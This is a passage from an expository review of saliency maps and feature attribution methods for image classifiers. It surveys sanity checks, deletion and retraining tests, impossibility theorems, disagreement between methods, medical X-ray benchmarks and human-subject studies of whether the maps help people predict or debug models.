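Drawing a saliency map also requires turning the scores into colours. Smilkov and colleagues found that photographs gave clearer maps when they used the absolute values of the gradients. The gradients are negative for a dark ball on a bright background, because making the ball darker raises the score, and positive for a white ball on a dark background. Without the signs, however, a viewer can't tell evidence for a class from evidence against it.

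A few pixels often have much larger gradients than the rest. If the colour scale runs up to the largest gradient, the map may look almost entirely black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. In one experiment, Bach and colleagues divided every score by the largest one in the image. Dividing by the largest score makes patterns visible, but it also makes a map whose strongest score is 0.01 look as vivid as one whose strongest score is 5.

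Some methods multiply the gradients by the image. Smilkov and colleagues warn that a sharp edge in the image can then appear in the map even if the gradients contain no edge. Such a map looks crisp and convincing partly because it contains a faint copy of the image.

With Grad-CAM, the engineer also chooses the layer. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers were much worse at separating one class from another. The choice of class matters just as much. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlighted the cat when they chose the class "tiger cat" and the dog when they chose "boxer". Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly identical maps for both classes.

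Explaining a class's probability instead of its score also changes what the map measures, because softmax makes each probability depend on the scores of all classes. A pixel can raise the probability of pneumonia just by lowering the score for "no pneumonia". When Simonyan and colleagues generated images typical of a class, they avoided this by using the scores before softmax.

### Where, but not what

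Even an accurate map with a full caption would show only where the evidence was. If a map colours the lower left lung, the model may have responded to the brightness of the patch, its texture, its blurred border or its shape. For Geirhos and colleagues' image of a cat with elephant skin, a network that relied on the skin and one that relied on the outline could both produce a map with the animal coloured in. Location is enough to reveal a problem when the model relies on something that plainly should not count, such as a metal marker in the corner.

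People often supply their own explanation of why the highlighted pixels mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The edges of damaged spots on the retina got positive scores and the insides got negative ones, so the researchers inferred that the network focuses on the boundary. That may be right, but the map doesn't show whether the network responded to the boundary's sharpness, colour or curve.

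This is less of a problem when the features have names. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a model that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy. One of the words the model relied on was "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion but appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, 99 percent of them in the atheism class. Because LIME scored individual words, a reader could see this fault immediately.

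Maps are particularly poor at showing properties of the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME's patches could not explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the tint is everywhere and greying out patches does not isolate it. The same problem would arise with an X-ray model that had learned to associate low contrast with a particular hospital's scanner. Its map might be faint all over, or might highlight the lungs because they fill most of the picture.

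Absence is also hard to show, because a map can at best colour the place where the missing thing would have been. Bach and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits, where the blank gap at the top of a "4" counted as evidence for "4" because a "9" would have a line there. When they inverted the highest-scoring pixels of a "3", the network read it as an "8". But the method depended on coding white pixels as −1 instead of 0, and the map is easy to interpret only because everyone knows what a 9 looks like. A doctor who sees a coloured patch of normal lung has no similar way to know which missing feature affected the model's output. Absence is easier to score in a table of loan data, where "missed payments: 0" has its own column.

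The scores also do not show how features combine. The earlier model that needed both a hazy patch and a blurred border computed max(0, *a* + *b* − 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values give each sign 0.5, exactly as they do when either sign alone is enough. A borrower refused over two problems would likewise see the same scores whether the bank needed both problems to refuse her or only one. If it needed both, fixing one gets her the loan, but if either is enough, she has to fix both.

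### Comparing classes and scoring shapes

Contrastive methods try to make clear which alternative a map refers to. Elisha and colleagues note that most saliency methods explain one class by itself. A simple contrastive method subtracts one class's score from another's and explains the difference. For example, haze that raises the scores for pneumonia and heart failure equally disappears from the map, and only signs that separate the two diseases remain.

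Smilkov and colleagues made an early version by scaling the map for each class to run from 0 to 1, subtracting one map from the other, and colouring the result red for one class and blue for the other. The scaling can mislead. Suppose haze scores 5 for both diseases, but the pneumonia map runs from 0 to 5 and the heart failure map from 0 to 10. After scaling, the haze scores 1 for pneumonia and 0.5 for heart failure, so it wrongly appears to favour pneumonia.

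Other researchers have changed the units that receive scores. A single pixel means little to a person, and a superpixel may cut one structure in half or merge several. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) describes earlier methods that group regions into trees, partly to reduce the number of calculations. It also describes Explain Any Concept, which uses a separate segmentation model to mark out meaningful regions. Scores for whole regions or object parts are easier to discuss than scores for pixels, but they depend on where the software draws the boundaries.

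MorphoSHAP divides an image into nested light and dark shapes and gives each one of eight sizes and one of six labels, such as "circle" or "elongated". It estimates each shape's Shapley value by replacing the shapes it leaves out with mid-grey. The result can be written as a sentence, such as "A large elongated structure and a small circular one supported the prediction." Because the labels mean the same thing in every image, developers can also add up the scores across a dataset to see which kinds of shape the model relies on to predict a class.

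Scoring shapes partly shows what the evidence was as well as where it was. But an elongated structure on an X-ray could be a rib, a blood vessel or a tube, and someone still has to identify it. Replacing a shape with grey also removes the texture inside it, so for the cat with elephant skin, MorphoSHAP could give a high score to a large shape even if the network had responded only to the skin.

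## Do saliency maps show what the model relied on?

Researchers have no known correct saliency map to compare against, so they test the maps indirectly. They damage the network and see whether the map changes, delete the highlighted pixels and see whether the output changes, or compare the map with a radiologist's outline of the disease. These tests need no volunteers, unlike studies of whether maps help people spot a faulty model.

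### Replacing what the network learned

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture. An edge detector doesn't use a trained network, so its output can't explain one. Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a real explanation should change when the network does.

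In its main test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output, until no learned weights were left. After each step it redrew the map for the same picture and measured how similar the new map was to the original map. A network with random weights cannot recognise a bird, so a map that is supposed to show why the trained network recognised one should change substantially when the weights are randomised.

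Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network was randomized, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed.

With integrated gradients, the ranking of pixels lost any relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, provided the researchers kept the plus and minus signs. But a viewer could still make out the bird, because the map contains a faint copy of the image. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that methods that multiply by the image leave this copy whatever the model's weights are.

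Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training pictures but does no better than guessing on new ones. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps again changed. Integrated gradients maps of handwritten digits changed mainly in their signs and still showed a recognisable digit, so an analyst could mistake them for maps of a properly trained network. The researchers give the example of randomly reassigning the diagnoses in a set of CT scans. If a map stays the same afterwards, it can't have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

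### Is the test fair?

The test images may partly explain the failures. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing else to highlight. The map for a random network may well therefore highlight the digit, just as the correct map for a trained network would.

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which they knew what the correct map should show. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. Because the two maps differed, guided backpropagation passed the randomization test, as did plain gradients. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to show which method is better.

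Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise does very well on the test. A map of random dots looks different every time, and in the test this difference counts as sensitivity to the network. Plain gradient maps are speckled, so noise may explain part of their good result.

Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising a network's top layers should not completely change a faithful map, because the lower layers stay intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, for example, the lake should be blank in the map both before and after. Some networks, such as ResNet, also pass a copy of each layer's input straight to later layers. Randomising one layer of such a network sometimes barely changed its outputs, and a faithful map should then barely change either.

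When Binder and colleagues covered the regions that each method ranked highest, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did better than gradients and integrated gradients. This nearly reverses Adebayo and colleagues' ranking. Binder helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation and so has an interest in the outcome, but the point about noise is mathematical, and anyone can check it.

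Developers can also adjust a method until it passes the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) does this for two existing methods by making the possible labels compete for each pixel. The test is still used, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports its results on it as evidence that its maps show what the model relies on. Failing the test is a good reason to distrust a method, at least on images where the network has to ignore something, but passing is much weaker evidence for a method because noise can pass too.

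### Deleting the highlighted pixels

In a deletion test, software blanks out the pixels that a map ranks highest, often in steps of 10 percent, and records how quickly the probability of the predicted class falls. Maps that produce a steeper fall score better.

An image full of blanked-out pixels is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the network's output may collapse even if the missing pixels didn't matter. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A ResNet-50 network classified 76.68 percent of ordinary ImageNet test photographs correctly, but only 0.5 percent after they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information had therefore survived, and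 the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

Remove and retrain (ROAR) deletes the pixels ranked most important from every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch. If the new network does badly, the deleted pixels probably carried information that the task needs. The researchers repeated this for 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs, and included random rankings for comparison.

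Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map, despite needing many more calculations. Only two variants clearly beat the random ranking, one that squares the noisy maps before averaging them and one that measures how much they vary.

After retraining, the test no longer examines the original network. Suppose an X-ray model relies entirely on the metal marker at the edge of the image, and a map correctly highlights it. If engineers delete the marker from every image and retrain, the new network may learn to recognise haze in the lungs instead. Its accuracy would then stay high, and the correct map would get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can hide a feature's importance in this way. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*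 (2019) notes that the retrained network can also learn from the positions of the deleted pixels.

The shape of the deleted area also affects the result. On CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that accuracy held up until 70 percent of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients were deleted, while deleting the pixels chosen by Grad-CAM lowered it. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM benefited from its smooth blobs. When they smoothed the maps from their own method, its score improved to about Grad-CAM's level.

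Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, confirmed the suspicion by deleting pixels without using a saliency map. They removed half of each picture in a collection of bird photographs and retrained. The retrained network was 71 percent accurate when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but 28 percent accurate when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so scattered gaps are easier to fill in than one large hole.

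They then blurred maps from several methods. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. ROAD is a later version of the test, meant to fix some of ROAR's faults. A good score on either test is therefore weak evidence that a map is faithful, particularly for methods that produce blob-like maps.

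Most deletion tests also measure one class at a time. Elisha and colleagues propose tracking the gap between two classes instead. If a map is meant to show why a dog is classified as a husky and not a shih-tzu, deleting the marked pixels should move the probabilities towards shih-tzu. A map that only locates the dog might pass an ordinary deletion test but fail this one.

### What the scores cannot tell a reader

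Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied mathematically whether someone who sees only the attribution scores can work out what the model would do if one feature changed a little. For example, a refused borrower might want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital might want to know whether its X-ray model responds to a watermark.

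Their main theorem applies under four conditions:

- The scores are complete, so they add up to the difference between the model's output and its average baseline output.
- If the model simply adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would get in a model that used that feature alone (linearity).
- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and at least some of the baseline lies outside the range the person is asking about.
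- The model belongs to a class flexible enough to include functions made of joined straight pieces, which covers ordinary neural networks with ReLU.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions. The theorem says that any rule for drawing conclusions from such scores satisfies

```
specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity
```

Suppose the borrower uses a rule based on the scores to tell whether more income helps or hurts in a given model. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest probability of detecting that income hurts, over all the models in which it hurts. Its specificity is its lowest probability of concluding that income helps, over all the models in which it helps. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both. According to the theorem, no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better combination of sensitivity and specificity than a guess that ignores the scores.

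For example, three banks might score applicants by income alone, and each might explain its score for a woman who earns £30,000 by comparing her with a baseline applicant who earns £20,000. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the difference between the two scores.

| Income | Bank A's score | Bank B's score | Bank C's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 (baseline) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
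| £25,000 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| £30,000 (the applicant) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| £35,000 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Attribution to income | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |

Banks A and B both report that income contributed +0.20, but a £5,000 raise would help the applicant at Bank A and hurt her at Bank B. Bank C reports that income contributed nothing, although it would treat her raise exactly as Bank A would. In all three cases the attributions add up correctly, but she can't use them to decide what to do. The proof constructs pairs of models like these for any two behaviours that a person might want to tell apart.

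This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to chance, but the image test was hard because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, and a single pixel rarely matters much.

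The theorem doesn't apply to every case. If the model is a plain weighted sum, all the methods recover its behaviour exactly. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes because they measure the model's response to such changes. Anyone who can run the model can also test a change directly instead of relying on scores. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model responds to any of ten pixels in a watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 percent, provided the output can't change too abruptly. The engineer who reran the refused loan application with double the income used the same approach on a smaller scale.

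*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that in very simple models, one group of correlated features is enough to make accurate scores for individual features impossible. It also proves a positive result for methods that score whole groups of features, which gives some support to scoring regions instead of pixels.

### When methods disagree

A developer who doubts one method can run another, but the second often gives a different explanation. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. They were concerned when the methods named different top features, ranked them differently, or disagreed about whether a feature helped or hurt, but not when only the numbers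 differed, since the methods use different scales. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. They measured, among other things, the share of top features that two explanations have in common and the share that also have the same rank in both. They also used rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the features in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

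On COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. The methods seemed to agree more when only their top five features were compared, but any two lists of five out of seven must share at least three. The methods disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 features, and more still on news articles, where each word is a feature. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top words appeared in the same position in both lists.

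On images, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored regions or individual pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored the same predefined regions and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Saliency methods measure different things, so disagreement between them does not prove that any of them is faulty. It becomes a problem when a developer treats one method's ranking as a list of what the model relied on. The reasons given to a refused borrower may then depend on which tool the bank chose, which matters if she goes to court.

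People choosing between explanation methods have little evidence to guide them. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on if the two differed. Participants picked Kernel SHAP in 67 percent of the disagreements in which it appeared and gradients multiplied by the input in 7 percent. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published. Another third were that one explanation matched their intuition, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Of the 14 who said they met such conflicts in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more accurate.

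*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods give more similar results. That would spare developers some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. Whoever produces an explanation can influence what it shows, so agreement between explanations from the same source is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Finding disease on chest X-rays

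Medical images come closer to having an answer key, because radiologists can mark where the disease is. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. It scored how well each map's strongest pixels matched the radiologists' marks, with 1 as a perfect match.

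For collapsed lungs, the eight saliency methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a U-Net, a network trained to outline the affected area, scored 0.404. For pneumonia, the methods scored between 0.160 and 0.519, while a network trained to draw boxes around the disease scored 0.596. Some gap was to be expected because the comparison networks had learned from radiologists' marks and the classifiers behind the saliency maps had not. Five of the eight methods also failed a weight randomisation test on the collapsed-lung data, and two failed it on the pneumonia data. For most methods, maps from separately trained classifiers agreed with each other less than the outputs of separately trained comparison networks did.

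Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten conditions. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven were significantly worse than the radiologists at locating disease. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small areas and complicated shapes. Grad-CAM did better when the model was more confident in its prediction.

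A saliency map may miss the disease because the map is inaccurate or because the model relied on something else. Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse to trace the thin rim of air around a partly collapsed lung, even if the network responded to exactly that rim. But if the network detects pneumonia from the metal marker, a faithful map highlights the marker and scores zero for overlap with the disease, while an unfaithful map that always highlights the lungs scores higher.

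Overlap scores alone can't distinguish between these two explanations. An engineer could cover the diseased patch, then the marker, and compare how much the output changes each time, though covering parts of an X-ray produces images unfamiliar to the model. An engineer could also build test images in which only one object can determine the answer, as Yona and Greenfeld did. The link with confidence that Saporta and colleagues found is consistent with the model causing some of the misses, but doesn't prove that it did. Either way, a map that points to the wrong place doesn't help a doctor find the disease.

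### Highlighting things that are not there

Many newer image models have no fixed list of classes and accept any phrase as a query. CLIP, for example, converts a picture and a phrase into two lists of numbers and measures how closely they match. A saliency method can then mark the parts of the picture that contribute to the match. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) found that these maps often highlight a prominent object when the phrase names something else. In a photograph of a horse and a dog, several methods also marked regions for the query "sheep".

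The cause is that such models give related words similar numbers. If the map depends linearly on the numbers for the phrase, which is exactly or roughly true of many methods, then for a picture of a dog

```
map for "sheep" = cos(θ) × map for "dog" + remainder
```

where cos(*θ*) measures how similar the two words are to the model. At a similarity of 0.6, the sheep map contains a copy of the dog map at 60 percent strength. Bilgiç and colleagues compared the names of all 1,000 ImageNet classes with one another, and the average similarity was 0.59. No pair had a similarity of zero.

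One test of saliency maps used 4,276 photographs with outlined objects. With CLIP, Grad-CAM's average overlap with the object was 44.7 percent when the query named the object correctly and 33.8 percent when it named something absent. For another method, paired with a similar model called SigLIP, the figures were 37.7 and 36.7 percent, so the average overlap was almost the same whether or not the query was correct.

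The proposed remedy is to remove from the query whatever it shares with related words before drawing the map. Averaged over nine combinations of method and model, this raised the overlap for correct queries from 48.2 to 51.6 percent, but the overlap for absent objects stayed at about 40 percent.

Such a map may be faithful, because a dog may really raise CLIP's score for "sheep" more than a lawn does. But most people would take the coloured patch to mean that the model had found a sheep. A radiologist who asked a similar model to show a collapsed lung could see a patch light up on a healthy X-ray and conclude that the lung had collapsed, which would be a much more serious mistake.

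### Making maps more stable

Maps can also change when the picture barely does, and some researchers try to prevent this through training. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made maps steadier when they added slight noise to the image. Unexpectedly, it also made the maps vary more relative to changes in the model's output. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, their measure of this instability rose from 11.0 to 13.1 for gradient maps. Adding a step that blurs the network's internal responses lowered it to 11.8.

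Accuracy can fall much more than it did on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the ordinary network was right 96.3 percent of the time, the adversarially trained one 70.8 percent and the one with blurring 66.6 percent. A hospital would be unlikely to accept that many extra errors to get cleaner maps.

Stability also doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since a map that never changed would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. Bhusal and colleagues checked faithfulness separately and found no loss, but they used the ROAD test, and Song and colleagues found that blurring a map usually improves its ROAD score.

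## Can people predict a model's behaviour after seeing saliency maps?

A faithful saliency map may not help people understand the model. Researchers often test this with a prediction task, in which a person studies some of a model's outputs and then guesses its output for a new case, because someone who understands how a system works should be able to predict what it does. A radiologist who can tell which X-rays the pneumonia model will get wrong knows when to overrule it and doesn't have to check every flag equally carefully.

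Asking people which explanations they prefer is easier than testing their predictions, but the answers mostly measure plausibility. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues had 455 people choose between pairs of explanations. For images, participants picked similar examples from the training data in 89.6 percent of the comparisons that offered them. This preference doesn't show whether people could use the examples to predict the model's behaviour.

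Prediction tasks need careful design too. If a model is right 95 percent of the time, someone who names the animal in each photograph will predict 95 percent of its outputs without knowing anything about the model. Researchers therefore include many of the model's mistakes. A map can also reveal the model's output without showing why the model produced it. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) describes an extreme case in which a map highlights the top half of the picture whenever the model detects a bird and the bottom half whenever it doesn't. Many studies therefore show maps while people are learning and remove them for the test.

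### Cats and horses

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues ran a test of this kind online with 64 people who had technical backgrounds. They retrained the VGG16 network to recognise 20 kinds of object in everyday photographs. They deliberately kept its performance below the best possible because they wanted to see whether people could learn its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

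Each participant saw 14 task images, seven for cats and seven for horses, and predicted whether the network would detect the animal. Each task image came with 12 similar photographs and the network's results for them. The network had correctly found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and falsely detected it in three. Participants also named two or three features they thought the network responded to, and rated their confidence. They earned £8, plus 50p for every correct prediction.

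The study had a two-by-two design with four groups of participants. Beside the 12 examples, one group saw saliency maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation, one saw bar charts of the network's ten highest class scores, one saw both and one saw neither. Nobody saw a map of the task image.

People who saw maps predicted 60.7 percent of the outputs correctly, and people who didn't predicted 55.1 percent, a difference of less than one answer out of 14. The p-value was 0.045, just under the usual limit of 0.05. If maps had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in 22. The score charts made no significant difference, and confidence was similar in all four groups.

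The network detected the animal, correctly or not, in 10 of the 14 task images, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71 percent, above the observed 60.7 percent. Participants did not know this proportion, although the examples offered a hint, since the network had detected the animal in nine of every 12.

The network's mistakes were harder to predict than its correct detections. Across all four groups, participants correctly predicted 79.4 percent of its correct detections, 46.9 percent of its false alarms and 36.7 percent of its misses. They expected the network to be right in 67.3 percent of cases, but it was right in only 42.9 percent. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from this breakdown, because they had not fully balanced the order of the tasks and had included no images in which the network correctly detected nothing.

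The maps had a much clearer effect on what people noticed. The researchers sorted the features that participants named into localised ones, which a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline, and general ones, such as background, colour or image quality. Localised features made up 83.9 percent of the answers from people with maps and 54.6 percent from people without. For horses, people with maps mentioned legs, tails and bellies far more often. They formed different ideas about the network, but these hardly improved their predictions.

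The study covered one network, one kind of map and two animals. The researchers chose task images with middling scores because people in their pilot studies had found high-scoring images easy to predict and borderline ones almost impossible. Different images could have produced a larger or smaller benefit.

### Snow, leaves and foxes

Maps seem more useful when a model relies on something that plainly shouldn't count. The usual evidence is an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier labelled an animal "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

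Participants first saw ten of a classifier's predictions without explanations, including a husky in snow that it had labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow that it had labelled "husky". More than a third trusted the classifier, and slightly under half suggested it was using the snow. Trust fell substantially after they saw LIME's explanations for the predictions.

The experiment had no control group. The same people judged the classifier twice, first without explanations and then with them, so some may have noticed the snow just because they had a second look. Coloured patches of any kind might also have made them look at the pictures more closely.

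Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a similar experiment that included the missing comparisons. One group saw no maps. Another saw maps computed without the model, which marked whatever stood out in the photograph. Six more groups each saw maps from a different saliency method. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new photographs without maps. Half of the outputs were wrong, so being able to tell a husky from a wolf did not help participants predict them.

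The study recruited 1,150 people online and used about 240 for each of three tasks. The second task used leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape, and the third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet-50 network often confused. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the three tests. A dagger marks methods that did significantly better than no map.

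| Maps shown while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Maps made without the model | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Plain gradients | 66 | 85† | 60 |
| Gradients multiplied by the image | 66 | 80 | 57 |
| Integrated gradients | 71 | 83† | 59 |
| SmoothGrad | 74† | 85† | 56 |
| Occlusion | 75† | 83 | 55 |
| Grad-CAM | 82† | 83 | 54 |

Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy on huskies and wolves by 20 percentage points, far more than the maps in the cat and horse study did. Maps made without the model gave no such benefit, so people were learning from what the maps showed and not just paying more attention. This is better evidence than the original experiment provided that maps can expose a shortcut. The gains on leaves were smaller, and no method helped on foxes.

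Colin and colleagues think the difference depends on whether knowing where the model looks is enough to work out its rule. A map that highlights the snow reveals almost the whole rule, but one that highlights a fox's ears reveals much less, because both kinds of fox have ears. The researchers measured how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that the maps helped less when the similarity was greater. The three tasks also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the similarity caused the failure.

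Methods that did well on a deletion test, which is meant to measure faithfulness, tended, if anything, to be less helpful to people predicting the model's behaviour. Deletion tests measure faithfulness poorly, so this doesn't show that faithfulness is unhelpful, but a developer can't use such a score to choose a map for people to learn from.

### Maps of the case in question

A doctor using an image model would normally see a map of the patient's own scan, not only maps of earlier ones. *HIVE*, by Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), tests what people can conclude from a map of the case they are judging. Each study had 50 participants recruited online, and several of the studies used Grad-CAM.

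In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its map and judged whether the prediction was right. When the model identified bird species, they accepted 72.4 percent of its correct predictions and 67.2 percent of its wrong ones. For photographs of everyday objects, the figures were 70.8 and 55.2 percent. Kim and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias, in which people take an explanation as support for what they already believe. But no group judged the predictions without maps, so participants may have trusted the model just as much without them.

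Another task showed four maps of the same photograph, one for each of four possible classes, with the class names hidden. Participants had to say which class the model had chosen, and random guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time. For birds, participants were right 69.2 percent of the time when the model was correct and 53.6 percent when it was wrong. For everyday objects, the figures were 48.0 and 35.6 percent. The maps therefore contained some information about the model's choice, though people often misread it.

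The maps gave much less information about whether the model's choice was correct. When participants had to pick the bird's true species from the same kind of display, they succeeded 71.2 percent of the time if the model was right. If the model was wrong, they succeeded 26.4 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing, so the maps would be almost no help in correcting the model's mistakes.

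People are also poor judges of how much a map has helped them. Across the methods Kim and colleagues studied, participants rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and at 3.5 after seeing their results. Several said they had expected to do better, and nobody said they had expected to do worse.

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings and performance directly, and added seven automated measures. They assigned 166 graduates in information or communication technology to see maps from LIME, Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photographs of one class with their maps and estimated how often ResNet-50 classified that class correctly. They then predicted whether ResNet-50 would classify each of six further photographs correctly.

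The three groups gave similar ratings for trust and satisfaction, but their performance differed a little. The Grad-CAM group's estimates were off by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for guided backpropagation and 21 for LIME. The Grad-CAM group misjudged 37 percent of the individual photographs, and the other groups misjudged 39 and 40 percent. Random guessing would have been wrong half the time. Grad-CAM's lead on individual photographs was statistically significant only over LIME.

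Guided backpropagation came first on four of the seven automated measures, even though its maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. Ratings, performance and automated measures therefore led to different conclusions about which map was best. A hospital that surveyed its staff to choose a map would have had no reason to prefer any of the three maps.

The way the maps were displayed may explain part of Grad-CAM's lead. Its maps appeared on top of the photograph, LIME's appeared over a faint copy of it, and guided backpropagation's appeared without it. Every group saw maps, so the results rank the three methods but don't show whether any of them was better than no map.

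### Rejecting a faulty model

Developers hope to use saliency maps to judge whether a model is fit to release. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling a model that identified dog breeds. They saw photographs, the model's labels and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Some versions of the model had a deliberate fault, such as wrong labels in the training data, scrambled weights or reliance on the background of the photographs.

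Participants firmly rejected the models with wrong labels or scrambled weights, but mainly because they could see that the outputs were wrong. They were less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds. Its median rating was 2 with plain gradients or SmoothGrad, compared with 4 for a sound model, and both models got 3 with integrated gradients. Most people said the maps had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

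In an automated check on a bird-and-dog model with the same kind of fault, the maps did mark the background, so they were probably not the main problem. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people can often judge a dog's breed for themselves and might rely more on maps in a field they don't know.

Everyone in that study saw maps, and it did not test whether a warning would help. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the effects of both maps and warnings in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model. They told some participants that the model might rely on an irrelevant cue and gave the others no warning.

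People who saw only the faulty model's predictions gave it a median rating of 4, with or without the warning. With SmoothGrad maps, the median was 3 in both cases. The maps seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only when people had both the warning and TCAV, a method that measures how much the model's prediction of a class depends on a concept, such as "stripes". Users have to choose the concept and supply examples of it, so they can't use TCAV to find a cue they haven't thought of.

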